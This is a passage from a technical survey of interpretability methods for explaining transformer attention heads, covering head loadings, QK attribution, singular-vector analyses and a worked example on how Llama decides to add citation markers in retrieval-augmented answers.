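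Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed that the calculation also works for transcoder features. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream, so the contribution of a head and source token is the attention weight times $e_i^\top W_{OV}^h x_s$. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to improve automatic labels. They give the language model that writes the label only the tokens that activated the feature or contributed strongly to it through some head. They also group a feature's examples by the heads and earlier features that contributed. If a feature is active for two different reasons, each reason gets its own description, and the language model combines the descriptions into one label.

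### Walking back through the layers

DFA goes back one attention layer. Kissane and colleagues repeat it to trace a feature through several layers of GPT-2 small, with the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some token, and split its activation by source token.
2. At an important source token, write the residual stream as a sum of residual stream features and an error, and split the contribution among them.
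3. Choose one of these features and split its activation among the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers.
4. Write the output of an important attention layer as a sum of attention features, choose one, and return to step 1 with its token as the new starting point.

Kissane and colleagues demonstrated this on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The most active attention feature in layer 10 got 0.52 of its activation from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". One of the residual stream features behind the contribution from "is" got part of its activation from attention layer 2, where they found the "Dave" feature whose weights are spread over many heads. They conclude that the model moves information about Dave to "is" and then to the end of the prompt.

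These numbers are evidence that this is one route, but not that it is the main one. The traced residual stream feature supplied 0.06 of the 0.52, while the SAE's error supplied 0.13. The MLP in layer 5 made the largest contribution to that feature, but the method can't trace through MLP layers because they aren't linear. The researcher also chooses which branch to follow at each step, so two people could produce different traces from the same prompt.

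### How routes multiply

An attribution graph avoids these choices because one backward pass adds up the influence along every route between two features. But the total doesn't show which heads were involved. Identifying them would require separating the routes, and there are usually far too many to do that.

In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross each attention layer in 13 ways, through one of the heads or along the residual stream. This gives 169 routes across two layers, 371,293 across five and about 138 billion across ten. The real numbers are higher because a head can also copy information from one token to another, where a later head reads it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) identifies this exponential growth as the reason that graphs built from transcoders don't assign edges to heads. Cross-layer transcoders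 don't help, because the attention layers still lie between the features.

One can compute the total influence that passes through a given head. However, a route through three heads counts towards all three totals, and the totals don't show which heads work in sequence.

Kamath and colleagues' solution is to place features between the attention layers, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. They call this *checkpointing* and tried three ways to do it:

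- *Multi-token transcoders* replace each attention layer with sparse features, each carried by a combination of heads in that layer.
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer add attention features to the graph alongside the transcoder features.
- SAEs on the residual stream after every layer replace the transcoders, and the graph has edges only between features in adjacent layers.

They adopted the residual stream SAEs because reconstruction errors from multi-token transcoders or attention SAEs accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the graphs.

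Without transcoders, however, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand or be impossible to interpret. The paths also get longer, because information that stays unchanged over ten layers needs a node in every layer.

### Head loadings

An edge between features in adjacent layers is the sum of a part carried by attention, a part carried by the MLP layer and a part carried directly by the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads of one layer, and each head's term is its *head loading*:

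$$L_h = f_s\, f_t\, \big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\; \alpha_h(p_t, p_s) .$$

The source feature has activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$ at token $p_s$, and the target feature has activation $f_t$ and direction $d_t$ at token $p_t$. The OV term measures how strongly the head maps $d_s$ onto $d_t$. The last factor is the head's attention from $p_t$ to $p_s$.

DFA uses the target feature's encoder, but this formula uses its decoder direction. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for finding which features are active, because no part of the model corresponds to it.

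Suppose a "surname" feature has activation 4 at "Smith" and a "citation formatting" feature has activation 3 at a later opening bracket, so the product of the activations is 12. The table gives invented numbers for three heads in the layer between the two features.

| Head | OV term | Attention to "Smith" | Loading | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 12 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.84 | 70% |
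| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 12 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.60 | 50% |
| C | −0.05 | 0.40 | 12 × −0.05 × 0.40 = −0.24 | −20% |
| Total | | | 1.20 | 100% |

Head B carries half of the total because its OV matrix converts the surname information so effectively, while head C weakens the connection. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would pick A and C and ignore B. The activations multiply every head's loading equally, so they affect the size of the edge but not each head's share.

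Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". In an ordinary attribution graph, a strong edge leads from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name but not how. The loadings showed that a small set of heads carried the connection. When the researchers removed one kind of feature from the keys that these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. (Which features the heads look for is a matter for the QK path.)

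They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the model's heads for this to work. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect self-repair is the reason. Head loadings describe a run of the intact model, so they can't identify heads that take over only after an intervention.

Many heads can also share a connection without any intervention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. In one example, accounting for 80% of the attribution took more than forty heads in the ordinary model but only five in the sparse one. Across ten attribution graphs, reaching 90% took on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. So in an unmodified model, the list of heads behind a connection may be too long for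 a simple explanation.

### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction heads

Models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features with the largest weight share for each head. The features for 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as when "A B C" is followed later by "A B" and the model should predict "C". This suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match, while 5.5 needs only a single repeated token.

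They then tested the idea without using SAEs. On sequences of random tokens, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.5's attention to that token was already about 0.7 after a one-token match, while head 5.1's was below 0.3 after one token and rose above 0.7 for longer matches.

Replacing the earlier of the two repeated tokens with a random one, in long matches from real text, left a match of one token. This reduced head 5.1's attention to the predicted token from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's attention to it was still 0.43.

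The features only suggested where to look. The evidence comes from the later tests, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the quality of the SAEs. The conclusion may not apply to other models, though. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier studied a two-layer model in which both induction heads used long matches.

### A revised account of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues left open how GPT-2 small represents the position of the repeated name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Kissane and colleagues found that the position information mainly depends on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

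They wrote the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" as a sum of features and an error, and set each feature to zero in turn. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when individually removed. Removing the error had little effect. All three features were active on repeated words. Two responded to words that had first appeared before "and", and the third to words that had first appeared after it. Path patching showed that the S-Inhibition heads use the same three features as input to their values, as expected from the original circuit.

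Most of the three features' weight comes from head 5.5. Its attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both the "before" and "after" cases, so a component map doesn't show the difference between them.

Kissane and colleagues checked this explanation by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with values from altered prompts. They reported the remaining logit difference on a scale where 0% is the difference with these outputs set to zero and 100% is the difference with them unchanged.

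- One set of altered prompts had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. Only the side of "and" on which the name first appeared stayed the same. The logit difference remained at 93%.
- Another set differed from the original only in that "alongside" replaced "and". The logit difference fell to 43%.

If the heads had counted the names or measured the distance between them, the large changes should have done more harm than the small one. The result is strong evidence that "and" matters. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the position information depends *solely* on which side of "and" a name is on, which is harder to accept. With five other replacements, the logit difference ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus". The model may treat "plus" as a kind of "and", or it may also use another cue. All the original prompts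 contain "and", so these tests can't show what the model does with names in sentences built differently.

Ge and colleagues independently found features related to "and" for the same task.

The revision covers only the middle of the circuit because the SAEs for other layers weren't accurate enough. Replacing the output of any one attention layer from 1 to 6 with its SAE reconstruction barely changed the average logit difference. Doing the same in layer 0, 7 or 8 lowered the difference noticeably. In layers 9 to 11, the replacement raised the difference but also changed the model's other predictions so much that the researchers took this as a sign of damage. The S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers are in layers 7 to 10, so the SAEs can't yet explain most of what happens after the position information reaches them. Kissane and colleagues suggest that late layers need a separate feature for each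 name, and that any one name is too rare for an SAE to learn its feature well.

### Finding heads from feature codes

All of these methods start from features and look for heads. Researchers can also use features to find the heads that belong to a circuit, without patching. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) collected 250 positive examples of a task, where GPT-2 small can predict the next token, and 250 negative examples, which are similar but have no right answer. In the negative examples for IOI, a third person's name replaces the repeated name.

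They averaged each head's output over all the tokens of an example and trained an SAE with 200 features on just ten examples, five of each kind. They then reduced each head's output to a single number, its *code*, which identifies the most active feature. A head scores highly if many of its codes occur only in positive examples. If $P_h$ and $N_h$ are the sets of codes that head $h$ produces on positive and negative examples,

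$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|} .$$

For example, if a head produces codes 3, 17 and 42 on positive examples and codes 3 and 8 on negative ones, two of its four codes are unique to positive examples, so its score is 0.5. Heads that score above a threshold form the predicted circuit. In another version, O'Neill and Bui count pairs of codes that occur together in two heads, which helps identify heads that work jointly.

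They compared the predictions with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for IOI, the greater-than task and the completion of Python documentation. Their method ranked each circuit's heads above the other heads more reliably than ACDC and two older methods, except in the pairwise test on Python documentation, where ACDC did better. It also found the Negative Name Movers, which the other methods tended to miss. The whole procedure usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small.

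O'Neill and Bui's method is fast because it leaves out the causal test. A high score means that a head's output differs between the two kinds of example, but later layers may not use the difference. The averaging also removes information about which token the head was working on, and nobody has labelled the codes, so the result is still a component map. The method is most useful for making a shortlist of heads for researchers to test by patching.

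### Rules for attention features

A list of contributing heads and tokens explains one activation of a feature. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that describe when the feature is active in general. They trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 small and related the head's output features to features of the residual stream that the head reads.

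Two scores, both computed from weights, define a rule. The *value score* measures how much an input feature raises the output feature if the head copies it, much like the OV term in a head loading. The *attention score* measures how strongly a feature at the current token makes the head attend to a feature at an earlier one. Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule:

- A *skip-gram rule* says that the output feature is active if one thing appears somewhere before another. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on "then" if "If" came earlier.
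- An *absence rule* says that something must not have appeared. Another feature is active at the end of web addresses, but less so if the text contains "twitter". The head then attends to "twitter", which lowers the feature's activation.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something has appeared. One feature grows stronger as the word "games" is repeated.

To test the skip-gram rules, they tried to predict whether each of 100 features per head would be active in a given text. About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The predictions got worse in later layers, where features also needed more rules. But the positive examples were the 100 texts where the feature was most active, and the negative examples were texts where it wasn't active at all, so the test left out texts with weak activations, which are usually the hardest to explain.

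Friedman and colleagues tested absence rules in the first layer by adding a distracting word to the start of texts that fitted a skip-gram rule. The feature's average activation fell, and fell further with each extra copy of the word. Absence rules are hard to find from the texts that activate a feature, because the distracting word tends to be missing from those texts. The researchers give different figures for how common these rules are, from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of features with skip-gram rules.

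The search also assumes that the features a head copies are the ones that made it attend. This holds for "If" and "then", but Friedman and colleagues point out that it needn't always hold. For example, a feature that is active after an adjective could come from a head that always attends to the previous token. The head would attend to the token because of its position and copy the information that it is an adjective, so a search for one feature that both directs the attention and gets copied would miss the rule.

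## Why a head attends where it does

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", an attribution graph with fixed attention weights shows only that some head copied the name from its first mention. It doesn't show why the head attended to that token rather than to "visiting" or "sad", which is the interesting part of the task.

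Kamath and colleagues report that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", for example, the graph leads back to the letter "B" in the list of options. If the model had wrongly answered "C", the graph would presumably also have led back to the letter "C" in the list.

Kamath and colleagues use *QK attribution*, which splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token (the query side) and one at the token the head might attend to (the key side). Ge and colleagues had done this earlier for the IOI task, but only for heads that researchers had already identified by hand. Kamath and colleagues choose the heads using head loadings.

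### Splitting the attention score

The method needs an SAE on the residual stream before the head. Each of the two vectors is then a constant bias $b$, a sum of active features and an error:

$$x_t = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_s = b + \sum_j g_j\, d_j + \varepsilon_s .$$

Here $t$ is the current token and $s$ the possible source. The features have activations $f_i$ at $t$ and $g_j$ at $s$. Since the score is bilinear, it multiplies out like a product of two brackets:

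$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \sum_j g_j\, \big(b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \sum_i f_i\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b\big) + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + E .$$

$E$ collects every term that contains an error. Dividing each term by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives its contribution to the attention score. If the model normalises the residual stream first, the analyst holds the scaling factors fixed, as in an attribution graph.

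The table shows an example with two features on each side. The numbers are invented, and the weights already include the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Query feature at the second "Aunt" | Key feature "first name" at "Sally" (activation 4) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "aunt or uncle" (activation 3) | 3 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.6 | 3 × 2 × 0.50 = 3.0 |
| "sadness" (activation 2) | 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 2 × 2 × −0.10 = −0.4 |

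The four pairs add up to 3.6. If the query-side bias and the "first name" feature contribute another 1.2, the errors contribute 0.7 and the remaining terms are zero, the score is 5.5. More than half of it comes from the match between "aunt or uncle" and "name of an aunt or uncle", and 13% is unexplained. The bias term represents this head's tendency to attend to first names, whatever the current token is.

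With real dictionaries the table has many more rows and columns, but most cells may be close to zero. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits scores in a similar way for crosscoders, a related kind of sparse dictionary, using averages in place of the bias. In its example text, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

### Induction

For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues looked at the heads that carried the edge from "Sally" to the output. The feature pairs behind these heads' attention scores suggested two rules working together, one that raises attention to any name and another that raises it to the names of aunts and uncles.

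The intervention that stopped Haiku from copying "Sally" supports the second rule. The researchers *steered* a feature, meaning they scaled its activation up or down while the model ran. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the QK path of the important heads. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

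"Sally" had a feature for the name of an aunt because another group of heads had moved that information from the first "Aunt". Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. In the two-layer induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, the corresponding head attends to the previous token, but here the content of the two tokens appears to matter too. Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the effect of position, though they expect it to be important. For example, if a text mentions several people with titles, a name should attend to the nearest title.

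A single head can also respond to several kinds of match at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". One contribution to the attention score pairs a "Mary" feature in the query with a feature for the token after "Mary" in the key, and another pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" features in both. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. If the head used only one query direction and one key direction, both matching pairs could not contribute strongly without at least one strong cross term. The table of contributions from each pair of query and key features must therefore have a rank of at least two.

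*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) provides indirect evidence for the same conclusion. Its sparse units, trained to replace attention heads, performed worse when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads.

Kamath and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Earlier graphs had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't explain why the model moved from one to the other. A limited set of heads carried these edges, and "opposite" features on the query side helped direct their attention. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

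### Multiple choice

Haiku answers "B" when asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carry information about "B" to the end of the prompt attend to the tokens of the second option. On the key side, their attention scores depend on "correct answer" features, which are active on 1945. On the query side, part of the score comes from the bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. The rest comes from features that are active when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

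Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B. In some runs, they also added these features at option A or C. These interventions changed the model's answer.

The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace how the two sets of features combined. QK attribution therefore explains how the model selects an answer it has already marked as correct, but not how it determines that the answer is correct.

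*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* objects to treating this as the general mechanism, because a mark on the answer's own tokens cannot work in every case. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes each option without having seen the question, since heads attend only to earlier tokens. The Llama 3 models nevertheless seemed to use a similar mechanism for both orders. As the post acknowledges, this evidence comes only from the heads with the largest direct effects on the output. The same heads could take part in two different circuits, or a "correct answer" circuit could act through other heads. Kamath and colleagues' steering results support their account for prompts where the question comes first, and the objection mainly limits how far that account extends.

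Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used QK attribution to study a case where this selection goes wrong. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When a statement before each question implied that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the right answer.

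The feature pairs that normally direct attention to the right answer were still present. But a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The same query feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features. Harm detection can favour the wrong option only if it lowers the right option's score more than the wrong option's.

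Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, as did steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The results for keys were less clear. Reducing "harm detection" on the right answer didn't reliably help, but increasing it on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%. Anthropic also couldn't explain how error terms interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature, and calls the whole study preliminary.

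### Checking whether a statement is true

When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says "Yes" if the prompt states that a banana is yellow and "No" if it states that a banana is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated colour.

Working backwards from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and working backwards from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features at "banana", but the differences between these inputs didn't explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant", so a graph without attention heads would have left this unexplained.

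The first edge went through what the researchers call *concordance heads*, where pairing "yellow" at the colour word with "banana" features raised the attention score and pairing "red" with "banana" lowered it. The second edge went through *discordance heads*, where these effects were reversed. Both kinds of head copied similar information from "banana" but converted it into different features. The comparison happened in the QK path, and its result determined which conversion the model performed.

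Kamath and colleagues intervened more specifically than in the multiple-choice case. On the yellow prompt, they added one "red" feature and reduced one "yellow" feature, but only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head also changed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that the model may accept a statement only if several checks succeed, but reject it if any one fails.

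The same heads distinguished between "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". At "23", the query included features for numbers separated by intervals of 5. When the second number was 5, the interaction raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while 6 had the opposite effect. The researchers again found no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. Two kinds of statement are too few to show how general these heads are, and Kamath and colleagues describe the conclusion as preliminary.

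### A score is not an attention pattern

QK attribution explains the score for one pair of tokens. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because the softmax normalizes them together. In the invented example, "Sally" has a score of 5.5. It gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 3.5, but only 12% if that token scores 7.5, although none of the terms in its own score have changed.

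A large contribution can also have no effect on attention. If one pair of features adds 3 to the score of every token, the softmax weights stay the same. In the expansion above, this applies to the query features' interactions with the key-side bias, because those terms are equal for all source tokens, although normalisation and position encodings can make them differ slightly in real models. Ranking terms by size could therefore place a term with no effect on attention near the top.

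The method gives terms for every token, including negative ones, so the information needed to avoid this is available. But Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for the terms that matter because they keep attention away from a competing token.

Position causes a separate problem. Many models use *rotary position encodings*, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text. The score for a pair of features then changes with the distance between the tokens, and this dependence doesn't come from anything in the residual stream. The expansion still works if the analyst includes the rotation in the matrix, but a pair no longer has a single weight for all distances.

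The number of terms also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. Head loadings reduce the work by letting the analyst examine only the heads and tokens behind an important edge. Training a model to use sparse attention also helps. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query-key token pairs than the ordinary one to account for 90% of an average edge.

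Describing a head for all texts would require looking at every pair of features in the dictionary. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* attempted this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives more than 250 million pairs per head. Liu and Deng also calculate scores from the weights alone, then apply a softmax across the key features to estimate how much attention each would get. This helps find features that a head responds to strongly, but in a real text the softmax is across tokens, and each token's key combines many features.

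Another option is to train the dictionary so that few pairs of query and key features interact. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* argues that separate sparse codes for queries and keys show which concepts are present but not which ones interact. The method therefore also learns a mask over the pairs, with a penalty that pushes most entries to zero.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

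An ordinary SAE learns to describe activations and takes no account of what a particular head reads. Some researchers avoid this, along with the SAE's reconstruction errors, by starting from the head's own weights. Any matrix has a *singular value decomposition*, which writes it as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s) .$$

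Each part pairs one query direction $u_k$ with one key direction $v_k$, with no cross terms. There are at most as many parts as the head's queries and keys have dimensions, often 64 or 128, compared with thousands of feature pairs.

The decomposition is exact, but the singular vectors might not match the model's features. The $u_k$ are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$, whereas features need not be. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when the two would align. They trained a small network to store more features than it had dimensions, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and added an attention head that had to attend when one given feature was in the query and another in the key. After training, the head's main pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. When the head had to detect 20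 pairs of features, all 20 aligned with pairs of singular vectors, and the features involved became nearly perpendicular to the others.

They also proved that when the head has one pair to detect, training leads to a matrix with a single part. Its directions match the two features exactly if all the features together are spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, correlations among the features shift the directions. When the researchers made the features as uneven as they estimate GPT-2's are, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was still above 0.75.

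Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the alignment between features and singular vectors was tested indirectly. If a head attends because of a few features and those features align with singular vectors, then a few terms of the sum should account for the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. For the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reconstruct this difference. The sparsity developed during training and disappeared when the singular vectors were randomly rotated with the singular values unchanged, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it.

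This is good evidence that singular vectors are a useful basis for describing attention, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature, since the researchers didn't examine features directly in the language models. They acknowledge that some singular vectors might instead follow directions that many features share. In the toy model, when a head had more features to detect than dimensions, some features had to share singular vectors.

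*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weights another way, into sparse units for queries and keys. In one head, a pair of these units lowered the score of a prompt's first token and raised the scores of most later ones. When the researchers removed the query unit, attention moved sharply to the first token. They describe this as a single selected case.

### Attention-causal communication

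Once a head's score is a sum over singular vectors, a researcher can ask which earlier components supplied each term. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method called ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. For one head attending from one token to another, it works as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at each token as the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the token embedding.
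2. Project each output onto each singular vector of the head. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate *signal*.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain why the head attends where it does, and the method repeats the steps for earlier heads. Because the method uses the full softmax, a signal counts only if it raises the attended token's score relative to those of competing tokens. The method also moves any bias and rotary encoding from the matrix to the token vectors, so each head has one set of singular vectors for all distances between tokens. It needs one forward pass of the model and doesn't require a trained dictionary or a second prompt.

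The table compares average graph sizes on IOI prompts for ACC++ and an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. The last column shows the share of signals for which a language model's description distinguished strongly activating contexts from random ones.

| Model | Components (earlier version) | Components (ACC++) | Signals (ACC++) | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
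| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller graphs meet the method's own criterion by construction, because the method stops only when the attention weight has fallen far enough. In separate tests, removing selected signals often also changed performance on the task. The share of interpretable signals is lowest in the largest of the three models, which is a concern for applying the method to much larger ones.

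ACC++ also found that, in GPT-2 small, the signals Name Mover 9.9 responds to in IOI prompts depend on the order of the names. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave a basketball to", 9.9 responds to a signal that four heads write at "Kelly", which the automatic labels describe as the second item in a parallel pair. When the right name comes first, it receives different signals, labelled as repeated or parallel structure in general. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that it matters which side of "and" a name is on. A single entry for 9.9 in a component map therefore covers two different reasons for attending.

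The method doesn't trace what made an MLP layer write a signal, so any path that reaches an MLP layer stops there. The threshold also depends on a rule of thumb, and the labels are only suggestive because a language model both writes and judges them.

### Contrastive covariances

ACC++ finds signals first and leaves their interpretation until afterwards. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that the researcher already has in mind, such as whether an item belongs to the category a prompt asks about. They collect a head's queries $q$, along with keys $k^+$ from tokens where the property matches and keys $k^-$ from tokens where it doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

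$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\, (k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\, (k^-)^\top\big] .$$

Whatever the two conditions have in common cancels out in $\Delta C$. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions that represent the property in the query and the key, and the number of large singular values gives the property's rank.

In a small attention head trained on two known properties, the method recovered the right ranks when the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few dimensions, the head represented the properties in superposition and the method could not separate them.

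Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attend to the items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of five categories had rank one, which gave a five-dimensional subspace. To test this subspace, they took the keys of an item in the requested category and of another item, and swapped the parts that lie in the subspace. Much of the attention moved to the other item, while the same swap in a random subspace of equal size had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the original item, so other properties also affect where these heads attend.

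The researchers found higher ranks in prompts that state which of nine objects is in which box and then ask about one of them. Some heads used both the order in which the pairs appeared, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box. When the researchers broke down individual scores, order and identity explained only part of each score.

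In Pythia, one to four singular vectors were enough for a head to attend to one token in one prompt. $\Delta C$ combines many prompts, so its rank of nine or ten isn't directly comparable. The rank didn't appear to depend on how many objects Lee and colleagues used, so it isn't simply a count of them.

Contrastive covariances also depend more on the researcher than the other methods do. Lee and colleagues note that the researcher has to know which property to look for, and that this property may not be the unit the model uses. For instance, they defined a property with several independent parts as a single feature, but their small trained head handled each part separately.

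## A worked example: deciding whether to add a citation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search for documents and put them in a language model's prompt. Some also instruct the model to mark what it takes from them with "[1]", "[2]" and so on. A marker can mislead readers even if the document it points to supports the statement. For example, a model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cite a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited document, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.

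The text looks the same in both cases, so *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP layers that determine whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation marker. No published study seems to have extended this component map to features.

### Relevant and distractor documents

Van Dort and Heuss gave the model short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, each with one document that was either relevant or a distractor. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The distractor is a random factual sentence of the same kind. Its subject and object have the same number of tokens as those in the relevant document, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researchers instructed the model to add "[1]" straight after anything it takes from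 the document. If the document is irrelevant, the model should answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

After the answer, the model can open a citation or end the sentence. The metric is therefore the logit difference

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{" ["}) - \text{logit}(\text{"."}).$$

Van Dort and Heuss used prompts from one template and kept only those where the model clearly preferred the bracket when given the relevant document and the full stop when given the distractor. This makes effects easier to measure, but the map describes only clear-cut cases. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in both directions and normalised the scores by the gap between the two runs.

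### Three proposed stages

| Stage | Main components | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | MLP in layer 0, at "Uganda" in the document | enriches the entity, so that the model can mark "Uganda" in the question as already mentioned |
| Middle | many heads and MLP layers in layers 10 to 20, including L15H8 (head 8 of layer 15) | check several conditions for citing |
| Late | MLP in layer 16, L24H13 and others, at the end of the answer | collect the earlier signals and favour the bracket over the full stop |

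The evidence for the early stage comes from swapping the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question. The swap was enough to restore or break the citation even though the question is identical in both runs, so some information about the document must have reached this position. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this information as a mark that the entity also appears in the document, which resembles the duplicate detection in the IOI circuit.

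In the middle layers, corrupting L15H8 alone removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Several components can each be necessary, so their corrupting scores can add up to more than 100%, and the 60% isn't L15H8's share of a fixed total. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites only if several conditions hold together, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. This would explain why the behaviour is easy to break and hard to induce, but it leaves the conditions unspecified.

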